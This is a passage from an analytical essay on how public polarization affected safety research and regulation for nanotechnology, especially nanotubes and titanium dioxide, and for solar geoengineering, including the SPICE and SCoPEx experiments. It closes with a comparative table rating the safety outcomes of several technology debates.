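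Later work filled part of the gap. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classed one stiff type of nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans but found too little evidence to classify the others. In 2016 Tatsuya Kasai and colleagues reported that rats that had inhaled that type for two years developed more lung cancers than rats breathing clean air, though not mesothelioma. The hazard depends on the kind of nanotube, so a rule covering all nanotubes, let alone all nanotechnology, would be too broad.

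### What regulators did

In late 2008 the EPA announced that companies could not assume carbon nanotubes were legally the same substance as graphite, which was already on its list of approved chemicals. Manufacturers then had to notify the agency before making new types, and the agency required some manufacturers to run inhalation tests on rats. In 2013 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, recommended that workers breathe no more than one microgram of nanotubes per cubic metre of air, though employers do not have to follow that limit.

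Titanium dioxide, a white pigment in paint, sunscreen and food, shows how hard it is to fit rules to particle size. The same institute recommended a limit eight times stricter for the finest particles than for coarser dust. European regulators have made decisions about the pigment in food and in powder form, but neither decision applies only to nanoparticles.

| Material or use | European Union | United States |
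|---|---|---|
| Nanotubes | Long, stiff, many-walled tubes classed as presumed carcinogens under a 2024 regulation | EPA review of new types, plus the voluntary workplace limit |
| Nanomaterials in general | Since 2020, companies must supply safety data on each nanoscale form they register | A 2017 EPA rule required one-time reports on existing materials |
| Titanium dioxide in food | Banned in 2022 | Legal up to 1 percent of the food's weight |
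| Titanium dioxide powder | Courts annulled its classification as a suspected carcinogen when inhaled | Voluntary workplace limits, stricter for finer particles |

The ban on titanium dioxide in food followed a 2021 opinion from EFSA, which could not rule out that the particles damage DNA. British and Canadian government scientists reviewed much of the same evidence and saw no need for a ban. The EU's General Court annulled the classification of the powder in 2022 because regulators had made a clear error in judging a study they relied on. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025. Forty years after Drexler's book, regulators in several countries still disagree about titanium dioxide, for reasons unrelated to self-replicating machines.

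### Did one fear crowd out the other?

The order of events counts against the idea that the quarrel caused the delay. The first warnings about nanotubes date from 1992 and 1998, but Joy's essay came out in 2000, so grey goo cannot explain why the warnings were neglected for the first eight years. Toxicologists became more active during the quarrel. By 2004 a team led by a NASA scientist and another at the chemical company DuPont had published experiments in which they put nanotubes into rodents' lungs.

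In some places the speculative fear seems to have helped. Bennett and Sarewitz describe the social and ethical provisions of the 2003 Act as a response to the debate that began with Joy. In April that year the House science committee held a hearing on the societal implications of nanotechnology. The committee heard from the president of the Foresight Institute and from Vicki Colvin, a Rice chemist who asked for more research on the toxicity of particles. The British report came out of a similar mixture of concerns. After the headlines about Prince Charles and grey goo, the scientists who studied the subject concentrated on particles.

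But the attention led to much less funding than one might expect. The National Science Foundation, which funds American university research, spent about $10 million on research into social implications in the first four years. That was less than 0.4 percent of all federal nanotechnology spending, whereas the Human Genome Project had set aside 5 percent. Historians, ethicists and social scientists did most of this research, not toxicologists.

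The best evidence that the quarrel did harm concerns reputations. Smalley played down the 1998 comparison with asbestos because he thought fear might weaken public support, which was much the same reason he gave for attacking nanobots. Someone with his influence could make both worries look like threats to the field. Nobody has documented a toxicologist who abandoned a nanoparticle study because of the dispute over assemblers, though researchers who were deterred from proposing one would have left no record. Most of the delay had more ordinary causes. Governments had set up their programmes to promote the technology, the EPA received a tiny share of the funding, and scientists lacked instruments to measure exposure.

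Drexler complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from serious issues. He named research paths and strategic competition between countries, not toxic particles, and his complaint is more convincing about those issues than it would be about particles. The trade group's lobbying removed a study of molecular manufacturing from an American law, and government funders mostly avoided the subject afterwards. The quarrel therefore did more to leave questions about assemblers unanswered than to delay research on particles.

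### Why there was no repeat of the GM dispute

In the early 2000s many people expected nanotechnology to provoke a controversy like the one over GM crops. Scientific American's *Nanotech* pointed out that some of the same campaigners were involved. In *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues observed that many saw the question "Is nanotechnology the next GM?" as critical to nanotechnology's commercial success. They thought a direct comparison was of limited value, but drew a narrower lesson from interviews with people who had regulated GM crops in Britain. Officials had assessed each crop's direct risks and had no way to consider concerns about corporate control or the combined effect of many crops, so people had to express such concerns as arguments about safety.

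Governments tried to hear such concerns earlier this time. In 2005 Greenpeace, the *Guardian* newspaper and two groups of university researchers sponsored NanoJury UK, in which about 20 residents of Halifax, in northern England, questioned experts over several weeks. A panel of 13 citizens in Madison, Wisconsin, did something similar that year. Both groups supported the technology in general and asked for more safety research and clearer labels. The panels involved only a few dozen people, far too few to have prevented a national quarrel, but they are evidence that campaigners and scientists were still willing to work together.

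Most people never heard much about nanotechnology. Toumey found almost no history of public reaction to it in the United States, and in a 2009 Hart Research survey, 68 percent of Americans had still heard little or nothing about it. Kahan's experiment suggests that information about nanotechnology could have divided people with different values, but few people ever received it.

The products also differed from GM soya. Buyers could see some point in clear sunscreen or stain-resistant trousers, and could easily avoid both. No scandal like mad cow disease came just before their launch. The closest equivalent involved a German bathroom spray called Magic Nano, which about 100 people blamed for breathing problems in the spring of 2006. Shops withdrew it within days. The episode might have ended very differently if government scientists had found nanoparticles in the spray, but their later tests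 found none.

People on both sides of the nanotechnology debate also worried about particles. In 2007 Dietram Scheufele and colleagues reported a survey in which American nanotechnology researchers were more optimistic than the public about the benefits but also more likely to expect new pollution and health problems. That year DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense published a joint method for assessing nanomaterials. The ETC Group and several trade unions rejected it as a way of avoiding regulation, but this hostility divided the industry's critics from one another.

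The label "nano" did not unite them as the vague label "GMO" had. It was perhaps too vague, since it covered computer chips and cancer drugs as well as cosmetics, and many companies stopped advertising it. European law has required the word "nano" on the ingredient lists of cosmetics since 2013, and shoppers have not noticeably objected, so a label alone evidently does not create opposing camps.

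In 2009 the French government began a national debate on nanotechnology, with public meetings planned in 17 cities. Activists associated with Pièces et Main d'Œuvre, a group from Grenoble, shouted down speakers and forced the organisers to cancel some meetings or move them online. The group objected to surveillance, military research and the power of industry more than to toxic particles, and it argued that taking part in the debate meant accepting the technology. Grenoble had just become a centre of publicly funded nanotechnology, so the activists had a large local target. The disruption ended much of the discussion, but it did not prevent regulation. Since 2013 French companies have had to file an annual declaration of the nanoparticles they make, import or distribute.

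In Mexico, fear of self-replicating machines led to violence. In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology near Mexico City. A small group called Individuals Tending Toward Savagery claimed responsibility and warned that self-replicating nanomachines could destroy life on Earth. The group opposed technological civilisation as a whole and admired the American bomber Theodore Kaczynski, so it might have attacked other scientists even if it had never read about grey goo. The Mexican public did not divide over nanotechnology, but nanotechnology researchers in the country had to start treating their mail as a possible danger.

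## How did the fear of weakening emissions cuts shape research on geoengineering?

Critics of GM crops and nanoparticles mostly worried about the products' possible effects. Many critics of geoengineering also worry about the research itself, because news of a possible remedy could weaken the will to cut emissions even if nobody ever used the remedy. This gives them a reason to oppose even a physically harmless experiment, and a stronger reason if the experiment looks likely to succeed.

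"Geoengineering" covers two very different kinds of technology. Carbon removal takes carbon dioxide out of the air, for example by growing forests or passing air through chemical filters, so it acts on the cause of warming. Sunlight reflection, also called solar radiation modification, leaves the gas in the air and sends a little more sunlight back into space. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, notes that many governments openly discuss carbon removal as part of their net-zero targets, while two proposed resolutions on sunlight reflection failed at the UN Environment Assembly. Most of the dispute over research has been about sunlight reflection, especially proposals to put particles into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather.

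### How particles cool the planet and why stopping is dangerous

Volcanic eruptions have already produced this kind of cooling. In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 10 million tonnes of sulphur into the stratosphere as sulphur dioxide gas. The gas formed fine sulphate particles that reflected sunlight, and the Earth's surface cooled by about 0.5°C on average over the following year. Such particles last about a week in the lower atmosphere but one or two years in the stratosphere, so a fairly small amount there has a large effect.

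The Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, used the eruption to estimate how much sulphur would offset a doubling of the carbon dioxide in the air. *Albedo Enhancement by Stratospheric Sulfur Injections* (Crutzen, 2006) started from the 6 million tonnes of sulphur that remained aloft six months after the eruption. Other scientists had calculated that this amount reduced the energy reaching the Earth by 4.5 watts per square metre, or 0.75 watts for each million tonnes. Doubling the carbon dioxide adds about 4 watts, so offsetting it would take about 5.3 million tonnes of sulphur (4 ÷ 0.75), and someone would have to keep replacing the sulphur as it fell out.

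Crutzen counted the particles' short life as a safety feature, because people could stop spraying if they noticed bad side effects and the atmosphere would recover within a few years. That is true soon after spraying starts, but the short life becomes a danger later. If particles had cancelled greenhouse warming of 0.2°C a decade for fifty years and the spraying then stopped for good, most of a degree of warming could return within a decade or two, leaving farmers and wildlife far less time to adapt. Specialists call this termination shock. A brief breakdown would matter much less, since the particles already aloft would allow time for repairs.

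### The taboo before 2006

Officials had discussed reflecting sunlight long before Crutzen did. In SRM360's *Different Takes* (2026), a set of recollections for the twentieth anniversary of his essay, the political scientist Ina Möller lists earlier examples. President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers suggested spreading reflective particles over the oceans in 1965. The EPA considered stratospheric sulphur in 1983 and thought it too uncertain, and the US National Academy of Sciences devoted a section of a 1992 report to geoengineering. Yet scientists did very little research. Ben Kravitz, who entered the field in 2007, recalls that it took him a couple of days to read every paper ever published on geoengineering.

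Crutzen argued that sulphate particles from burning fuel contributed to more than 500,000 early deaths a year but also cooled the planet, so cleaning the air would bring warming that the pollution had been preventing. He called the international effort to cut emissions "grossly disappointing" and wrote that research on climate engineering "should not be tabooed". He wanted to start with computer models and, if the results were encouraging, move on to small tests in the atmosphere. He also insisted that nobody should use the idea to justify inadequate climate policies.

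The journal published the essay with six critical commentaries. In one, Ralph Cicerone, then president of the National Academy of Sciences, wrote that some people had opposed publication even after peer review, for reasons that were not wholly scientific. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt explained the worry in a news story reproduced in BioEd Online's *Should we flood air with sulphur*. "There are clearly people who don't want to do anything about greenhouse gases," he said, and they would seize on an idea like this.

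Cicerone's remark is better evidence of suppressed research than anything in the nanotechnology case. But the taboo did not stop all research. Govindasamy Bala and Ken Caldeira began modelling sunlight reflection in 1999 and published their results without a Nobel laureate's support to protect them. Möller adds that American and British institutions, including the US Defense Department, were already holding workshops and writing reports in 2003 and 2004. Research might have grown without Crutzen, though probably more slowly.

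### Four ways of posing the issue

Crutzen presented sunlight reflection as an "escape route" in case temperatures rose quickly. Under this emergency frame, the main questions are how quickly and how well the technology would work, and the main experts are atmospheric scientists and engineers. People can support the technology without thinking it is good if they think it might be less bad than a climate disaster.

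Other people ask who would decide. Mary Church of the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaign group, says that cooling would create winners and losers and raise the question of "who gets to control the global thermostat". On this view, diplomats and the governments of poor countries matter as much as chemists. Some fear that a reckless country or billionaire would act alone. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that such rogue players are unlikely to take control. The finding offers less reassurance about a group of powerful states acting together.

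A further worry is that research leads to use. The philosopher Dale Jamieson warned in 1996 that studying a technology often leads people to develop it without deciding to. Scientists build careers around it, companies file patents, and a government that has paid for a working system may find it hard not to use it.

The moral hazard frame is the worry that geoengineering could weaken emissions cuts. The term comes from insurance, where people who have cover may take less care. Many critics hold this worry along with others about control and eventual use. But each worry needs different evidence, and a successful test of a particle would reassure someone thinking about emergencies while alarming someone who fears eventual use.

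### The moral hazard argument and its tests

As an argument against research, the moral hazard claim needs four premises.

1. Research leads people to believe that a cheap remedy for warming may become available.
2. People who believe this make or support smaller emissions cuts than they otherwise would.
3. The extra emissions do more harm than the research, or any later use of the technology, prevents.
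4. No way of conducting or presenting the research would avoid this harm at an acceptable cost.

People often stop after the second premise and assume that any reduction in effort settles the matter. *Geoengineering*, a book by the climate economist Gernot Wagner, compares the problem to seat belts. A driver who wears one may drive somewhat faster, which can be reasonable if the belt reduces the danger by more than the speed increases it. Reflecting sunlight is a poor substitute for cutting emissions, though, because carbon dioxide would continue to acidify the oceans, and every extra tonne would add to the warming that the particles mask. The third premise is therefore plausible if people cut emissions much less, but doubtful if they cut them only slightly less.

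Researchers have mainly tested the second premise. In an experiment published in 2016, Christine Merk and colleagues told some of their roughly 650 German participants about stratospheric particles, then let participants spend money on offsetting their carbon emissions. Those who had learned about the particles did not offset less, and if anything offset more. In a 2021 study, Todd Cherry and colleagues asked Americans to vote on a hypothetical carbon tax and also found no sign that learning about sunlight reflection reduced support for the tax. Kahan's geoengineering experiment was consistent with these results. One explanation is that the idea of spraying the stratosphere frightens people into taking climate change more seriously.

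Carbon removal may have a different effect from solar geoengineering because it sounds less alarming. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues reported in 2017 that people who read about carbon removal saw climate change as less of a threat, which slightly weakened their support for cutting emissions. If this holds more widely, carbon removal, which governments already include in their plans, poses more of a moral hazard than solar geoengineering, which campaigners oppose most.

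In a study published in 2022, Talbot Andrews and colleagues tested this fear with a game in which groups of players had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player in each group, the policymaker, could use geoengineering, and the others chose how much to contribute to ordinary emissions cuts. Those players kept contributing when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, and so avoided geoengineering even when it would have left everyone better off.

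These experiments are some evidence against the idea that ordinary people would lose interest in cutting emissions. They provide much less evidence about governments and fossil fuel companies, which have far more influence on emissions and stand to gain from delay. In 2008 the American politician Newt Gingrich opposed a bill to limit emissions and promoted geoengineering as a cheaper alternative. The episode shows that politicians will use this argument, but the bill already had many opponents, so its failure does not show that the argument changes outcomes. Global carbon dioxide emissions in 2025 were more than 25 percent above their 2006 level, according to SRM360. For most of that time, few voters had heard of the proposal to put particles in the stratosphere, so weak climate policy evidently has other causes.

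### Two attempts at rules in 2010

In March 2010 about 175 people met at Asilomar to discuss how to govern climate experiments. Biologists had agreed on rules for recombinant DNA there in 1975. The participants in 2010 endorsed general principles, such as that research should be open, serve the common good and involve the public. Public funders could enforce the 1975 rules, but nobody at the 2010 meeting could bind a government that might someday want to cool the planet. Critics objected that the head of the fund behind the meeting had recently worked for a company that hoped to profit from fertilising the ocean.

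That October the countries in the Convention on Biological Diversity, meeting in Nagoya, Japan, adopted a decision inviting governments to prevent geoengineering activities that might affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for them. The decision exempted small studies in a "controlled setting" that were needed to gather specific data and had undergone an environmental assessment. The ETC Group, which had campaigned against nanoparticles, presented the decision as a moratorium. But it is not legally binding, the United States has never joined the convention, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a balloon in the open air is in a controlled setting.

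### SPICE, a hose and a balloon

SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) was a publicly funded British project that consisted mostly of modelling and laboratory work. The researchers also planned to fly a balloon about one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump a small amount of water up a hose. They wanted to measure how the balloon and its tether moved in the wind to judge whether a much larger balloon could deliver particles from a height of 20 kilometres.

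In September 2011, while the ETC Group and dozens of other organisations were demanding that the test flight be cancelled, the funders postponed it and asked the team to consult more widely. *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013) describes what the team heard in 29 interviews and a workshop. Campaigners and scientists largely agreed that the test posed no direct environmental risk but was contentious and needed more discussion. One participant said, "The trial wasn't risky, but it was being done for a reason". The team had chosen people likely to be critical but constructive, so their views may not represent the public's.

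A patent application for the balloon technology, filed before the project started, named two SPICE researchers as inventors, although they did not own the rights. To critics who saw the test as a step towards use, this looked like proof. In May 2012 the team abandoned the flight, citing the lack of rules for such research and uncertainty about the patent.

At about the same time, scientists on an American project called E-PEACE ran an outdoor experiment on cloud formation. The experiment was clearly relevant to geoengineering, but they did not call it geoengineering research, and it attracted less attention. Stilgoe and colleagues conclude that regulators cannot settle such disputes by exempting experiments below some level of physical effect, because many people object to the purpose of the research. The difference in attention also suggests that researchers who state their purpose openly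 may face more opposition than those who leave it out, which would discourage openness.

### SCoPEx, a plume in the stratosphere

SCoPEx, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment, would have come closer to testing the hazards. Its Harvard designers planned to send a balloon with propellers up to about 20 kilometres and release between 100 grams and 2 kilograms of a mineral dust such as calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk. The balloon would then have flown back through the plume to measure how the particles spread, whether they clumped together and how they altered the surrounding air.

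When particles clump, they reflect less light for their weight and fall sooner, so a cooling programme would need more material. The chemistry also matters because sulphate particles help to destroy ozone. After the Pinatubo eruption the world temporarily lost about 2.5 percent of its ozone, and some scientists hoped that chalk dust would do less damage. SCoPEx's planned releases were tiny. Crutzen had considered injecting at least a million tonnes of sulphur a year, 500 million times the mass of the largest SCoPEx release.

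The team first wanted to test the balloon and its equipment over Kiruna, in northern Sweden, in the summer of 2021, without releasing any particles. In February, the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami people in the region, and several Swedish environmental groups asked the team to stop the project. They objected that nobody had consulted them, and warned of catastrophic side effects and damage to the effort to end carbon emissions. On 31 March, the project's own advisory committee recommended delaying the flight until the team had consulted people in Sweden, and the flight never took place. Harvard announced in 2024 that it would not proceed with SCoPEx (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*).

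Cancelling the SPICE flight deprived engineers of some information about tethers, but the flight was not designed to study the dangers of cooling the planet. The loss of SCoPEx mattered more because it would have produced data on particle size and chemistry that bear directly on side effects. In both cases, the people in charge cited the public dispute, or questions it had raised, as a reason for stopping or waiting, which is strong evidence that the dispute blocked outdoor research. Moral hazard was only one of the concerns in that dispute, along with consent, ownership and fear of eventual use.

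### The call for non-use and the letters for research

In January 2022 academics led by the political scientist Frank Biermann proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering, and hundreds of researchers signed the proposal. The group asked governments to refuse public money for developing the technology, ban outdoor experiments, grant no patents, reject deployment and oppose its promotion in international institutions.

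The signatories' best argument is that no existing institution could run a cooling programme fairly. Because of termination shock, the world might have to maintain the programme for many decades, through wars and changes of regime, while countries disagreed about the right temperature. More research on particles would not solve this problem, but it could create companies and scientists with an interest in going ahead, and give governments an excuse to put off emissions cuts.

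In February 2023 more than 60 scientists, including the climatologist James Hansen, published an open letter in favour of research, and another group of academics called for balance later that year. They stressed that supporting research did not mean supporting use. Their best argument is that a frightened government may someday consider cooling the planet whether or not scientists have studied it. Research could reveal a fatal flaw before that government acted, while a ban on public research would leave it relying on guesses or on the technology's sellers.

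The two positions differ on the factual question of whether research does more to make the use of geoengineering likely than to improve the eventual decision about it. Nobody has good evidence on this. Two decades of modelling after Crutzen's essay did not lead any government to start cooling the planet, which is mildly reassuring, but companies that want to sell cooling emerged in the same period.

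### British experiments, private firms and American bans

By 2026 geoengineering was much more respectable. More than 250 people attended a three-day summit in Reykjavik that October, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). Some of the old discomfort remained. The climate scientist Jessica Wan told O'Callaghan in *'It's extremely controversial'* (2026) that geoengineering had been "pretty taboo for a long time".

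Britain now has a large public programme of geoengineering research, on which the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder, is spending £56.8 million across 22 teams. Symes (2026), in *Exploring Climate Cooling*, argues that the risks of learning more should be weighed against the risks of the 2.8°C or more of warming that current policies would bring. ARIA's *Exploring Climate Cooling* lists five outdoor experiments. Only one has begun with ARIA's money, a project in northern Canada that pumps seawater on to Arctic ice to thicken it. None has taken place in Britain. A team that wants to electrically charge patches of fog hopes to start in the winter of 2027, and a test of seawater spray will not start before 2028.

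The agency seems to have learned from the earlier cancellations. Before an outdoor experiment, a team must consult local people and publish an independent environmental assessment, and an oversight committee then makes a public recommendation. Researchers must release their data and let others use their patents free of charge for research. The fifth experiment would answer part of SCoPEx's question without releasing any material. An uncrewed glider would carry milligrams of mineral dust through the stratosphere in a container and bring it back so that scientists could see how the dust had aged. The experiment cannot show how a free plume spreads or clumps.

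Private firms face fewer such demands. Stardust, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, has raised $75 million to develop its own secret type of particle and hopes to sell to governments. It says it is doing research, not deployment. *Solar Geoengineering in 2025*, a newsletter, reported that the company planned airborne tests from April 2026 and aimed for deployment by the end of the decade. Amyad Spector, one of its founders, co-wrote *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* (2026), which argues that engineered particles could help build the measuring tools any decision would require. The argument may be right, but Stardust would profit if it were accepted.

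Make Sunsets, a small American start-up, has gone further by releasing balloons carrying sulphur dioxide and selling "cooling credits". After it launched balloons in Mexico without permission in 2022, the Mexican government said it would ban solar geoengineering experiments. The firm's balloons are far too small to affect the climate, and Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reports that it has 13 months of cash left. Still, a company with no scientific programme released material in the stratosphere, while Harvard's researchers, who had agreed to outside oversight, did not. The cancellations did not necessarily give rise to such firms, since investors might have backed them anyway.

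American opposition increasingly comes from people with no interest in protecting emissions cuts. Believers in "chemtrails" think the white trails behind aircraft, which are mostly ice, contain secretly sprayed chemicals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research* (2026) blames this belief for geoengineering bans in Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida. Legislators in 29 states introduced 70 such bills in the latest session, though only one became law. The belief has also reached Britain, where a resident of Greater Manchester reported planes "spraying the sky" in 2025 and asked ARIA what its experiments had used. ARIA replied that it had no experiments there.

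Florida's ban applies to anyone who releases a substance "for the express purpose of affecting" the temperature, weather, climate or sunlight. A scientist therefore may not release even a few grams of sulphur dioxide to study cooling, although a power station can emit the same gas within pollution limits. The rule is poorly suited to the hazard because the gas behaves the same way whatever the reason for its release.

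The Kenai Peninsula Borough in Alaska took another approach after a company surprised residents by seeding clouds near the town of Homer in the summer of 2026. In October the borough began requiring anyone who wants to modify the weather or climate to disclose their plans and get a permit, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Climate Permitting Works* (2026). The federation, which favours research, calls the ordinance a global model. It may be a good one, but nobody yet knows how the borough will treat a controversial application.

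These alliances do not divide very well into two camps. Environmental campaigners and chemtrail believers both want prohibitions but share few other beliefs about the climate, and some supporters of research hope never to use the results.

### What remains unmeasured

In September 2026 a scientist told a New York panel that sunlight reflection had no "showstopper" risks (*Solar geoengineering has no ‘showstopper’ risks, scientist tells New York panel*, 2026). That same month Gruener (2026), in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, wrote that nobody could yet say whether the world could ever use stratospheric particles responsibly, and introduced a list of 45 research activities meant to find out. Both statements can be true, because a technology with no known fatal flaw has not been proven safe.

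Outdoor tests could settle only some of the open questions.

| Unknown | What models can do | What a small outdoor test could add |
|---|---|---|
| How fresh particles spread and clump | Estimate it from theory and laboratory data | Direct measurements in a plume |
| How new materials affect ozone | Estimate it from laboratory reactions | Evidence of how the material ages in real conditions |
| How sea spray changes clouds | Give uncertain estimates | Local measurements |
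| How rainfall would shift by region | Give a range of results | Almost nothing, because the effect would be too small |
| Whether governments would cut emissions less | Explore assumptions | Nothing |

Models consistently show that stratospheric particles could begin to lower the average temperature within months. Their projections of regional rainfall differ, and Lazard notes that in some places they differ even on whether it would rise or fall. SCoPEx could not have shown whether the Indian monsoon would fail. Better models could reduce part of the uncertainty about rainfall, but natural variation in the weather would limit any forecast.

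Volcanoes provide some of the missing evidence. Matthew Watson, who led SPICE, now runs a British-funded project that flies drones through eruptions to study their particles. But an eruption releases sulphur in a single pulse, whereas a cooling programme would add material continuously for decades, perhaps a dust that no volcano produces. Scientists would learn some of the regional effects only after someone had begun to cool the planet, and it could then take years to distinguish a harmful change in rainfall from natural variation.

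## Did the debates that split early do worse on safety?

Scientists divided over geoengineering before they had studied its hazards, whereas researchers had field-tested GM crops for years before most Europeans turned against them. If splitting into camps early harms safety, geoengineering should have a worse record than GM crops.

The ratings below use the five measures of a safety outcome. "Good" always means a good result, so "good" for harm means little harm, and "good" for unasked questions means people raised most of the plausible dangers. An asterisk marks a rating that a fair reader could dispute.

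| Debate | When and among whom it split | Harm done | Hazards learned about | Fit of the rules | Questions left unasked | Benefits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1976 to about 1980, scientists against activists and some politicians | Good | Good* | Good* | Poor | Good |
| GM crops, United States | From the 1980s, activists against industry, with little division among the public | Mixed* | Mixed | Poor | Poor* | Good* |
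| GM crops, Europe | 1996 to 1999, the public and then governments | Good | Good* | Poor | Mixed* | Poor* |
| Nanotechnology | 2000 to 2003, specialists, mainly over assemblers | Good* | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed* | Good |
| Geoengineering | Before 2006, climate scientists, then campaigners and politicians | Good | Poor* | Poor | Good* | Unknown |

Recombinant DNA research has caused no known epidemic, and nobody has used geoengineering on a scale that could hurt anyone. European farmers planted too few GM crops for much to go wrong. American farmers got weeds that survive glyphosate, though heavy spraying can breed resistant weeds among ordinary crops too. Weedkiller also drifted on to their neighbours' fields. Nanoparticles have caused no known wave of disease, but cancers from inhaled fibres can take decades to appear.

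Biologists tested the main fears about recombinant DNA within a few years, although critics wanted more tests than they got. American researchers quickly worked out whether pollen from GM corn threatened monarch butterflies, but paid much less attention to resistant weeds. In Europe, public money paid for the British farm trials and for careful rat studies, although the rat studies came late. Toxicologists were slow to follow up the first warnings about nanotubes, but they learned which kinds are most worrying. Geoengineering researchers have computer models and data from volcanoes, but have done very few outdoor experiments.

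The NIH loosened its rules on recombinant DNA as evidence accumulated, although the rules never bound private companies. Under both the American and the European rules for GM crops, two plants with the same trait can face different reviews because of how breeders made them. Regulators have written some well-targeted rules for nanotubes but still disagree about titanium dioxide. Whether Florida's geoengineering ban applies depends on why someone releases a gas, regardless of its effects.

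The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda. Few Americans asked how GM crops would affect weeds and milkweed, though some specialists did. British wildlife advisers worried early about farmland birds, but Europeans also said little about resistant weeds. Campaigners got nanoparticles on to the political agenda, while lobbyists got a study of molecular manufacturing removed from a law. Critics of geoengineering have already asked who would control it, who would suffer and what would happen if it stopped, although no one has used it yet. This comparison can't include questions that everyone has missed.

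Recombinant DNA research lost two or three years at most, and nanotechnology products went on sale without much delay. American farmers could plant GM crops, though some had reason to avoid varieties that European customers would reject. Europe's halt on approvals did some harm to its own farmers, and Kenya's import ban lasted ten years. The size of these losses depends on how useful the blocked crops would have been. For geoengineering, nobody knows whether cooling the planet would do more good than harm.

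### Does the timing fit?

Geoengineering split earliest relative to the study of its hazards, and its rating for learning about hazards is poor. Nanotechnology came next and is rated mixed, followed by recombinant DNA and then GM crops in Europe, which are both rated good. This is the order the hypothesis predicts.

This match is weak evidence. If timing made no difference, those four ratings would still fall in that order one time in twelve. If each of the five measures had that chance of matching, at least one would match about a third of the time. Anyone filling in such a table also knows how each debate ended, which could influence the ratings. The American debate over GM crops divided the public less than the European one, so it should have a better record, but its rating is worse.

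The ratings for unasked questions are almost the reverse, with geoengineering doing best and recombinant DNA and American GM crops doing worst. In both of the worst cases, a small group agreed early on a narrow set of questions. The agreement at Asilomar in 1975 gave little attention to weapons, and the American framework of 1986 gave little to resistant weeds. Early agreement can therefore also leave hazards unexamined, even when nobody blocks a study.

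The order of events within each case is more informative than the ratings. Scientists and officials neglected the first warnings about nanotubes for years before the dispute over assemblers began. Hazard research on GM crops continued after the European public split, and the British farm trials happened partly because of the political fight. Geoengineering is the only case in which the people who stopped or postponed experiments clearly cited the dispute, or questions it had raised, as a reason. Many critics of geoengineering oppose the research itself, which may matter more than when the debate split, because people who only doubt a product's safety have a reason to want it tested.

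### What else could explain the pattern?

Some technologies may be both harder to study and more likely to divide people. Small outdoor tests cannot reveal geoengineering's regional effects, so scientists would probably know less about them than about the effects of GM maize even if the debate had not become polarized. A few governments could also impose geoengineering on everyone else, so people have good reason to argue about it early.

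*Social Control of Technological Risks* identifies other features that make a risk both contentious and hard to control. Some risks involve a newly discovered way of causing harm. In the 1970s, for example, scientists found that chlorine from refrigerants and spray cans could destroy ozone. Companies were already selling these products, so even an uncertain finding immediately threatened their business. Other risks depend mainly on how people respond to a technology, as with the fear that geoengineering will weaken emissions cuts. In both cases, the same feature can cause both conflict and ignorance.

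Nuclear power is a useful check because it divided the public deeply but has killed relatively few people. The article puts the expected deaths from the Chernobyl accident at about 4,000, mostly from later cancers, and compares this with an estimated 13,200 American deaths from coal-fired power stations in 2010 alone. It attributes nuclear power's good record partly to fear of accidents, which left almost no political opposition to strict safety controls.

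It may also have led to deaths if utilities burned coal instead. Stern and colleagues note that utilities eventually cancelled every American reactor ordered after 1974. But opponents were only partly responsible. Hansen and Tickner point out in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* that by late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities had postponed 122 of 191 planned reactors and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected.

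The lack of a counterfactual is just as serious a problem for GM crops. America and Europe debated roughly the same technology, but Europe also had mad cow disease, different laws and far fewer GM fields. Europe avoided most of the weed problem largely because its farmers did not plant the crops, so its better rating for harm partly has the same cause as its lost benefits. The two debates also influenced each other, since European regulators could read the American monarch studies and American exporters had to satisfy European buyers.

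The four technologies are not independent cases either. Governments held citizens' panels on nanotechnology because they remembered the dispute over GM crops, and climate scientists met at Asilomar to discuss geoengineering because biologists had met there to discuss recombinant DNA. If a later debate went well, that may be because people had learned from an earlier one that went badly.

Rules can also be poorly matched to risks for reasons that have little to do with polarization. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, examined 15 European laws and court decisions. They found no clear standard for how serious a hazard or how uncertain the evidence must be before precaution is justified, though courts were more consistent than legislators.

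Finally, all four debates are well known because they were controversial. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues (2013), in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants*, show how badly such a selection can mislead. The political scientist David Vogel had argued from prominent cases that America regulated risks more strictly than Europe until about 1990, and that Europe was stricter afterwards. Wiener and colleagues, who had published a rival book, mostly agreed with him about the individual cases, including GM food. But of 100 risks they drew at random from a long list, only five followed his pattern. For about a third of the 100, America and Europe had been equally strict throughout.

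Vogel replied that he was interested only in important risks to health and safety caused by business. Wiener and colleagues then roughly counted the business-caused risks in their sample and found his pattern in five of 80. Accurate case studies can evidently support a false generalisation, and four is a very small number of cases.

### Asbestos and leaded petrol

The strongest evidence against the hypothesis comes from hazards that caused enormous harm while there was little public debate about them. In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of 14 case studies of warnings that governments had acted on too late, and it published a second volume in 2013.

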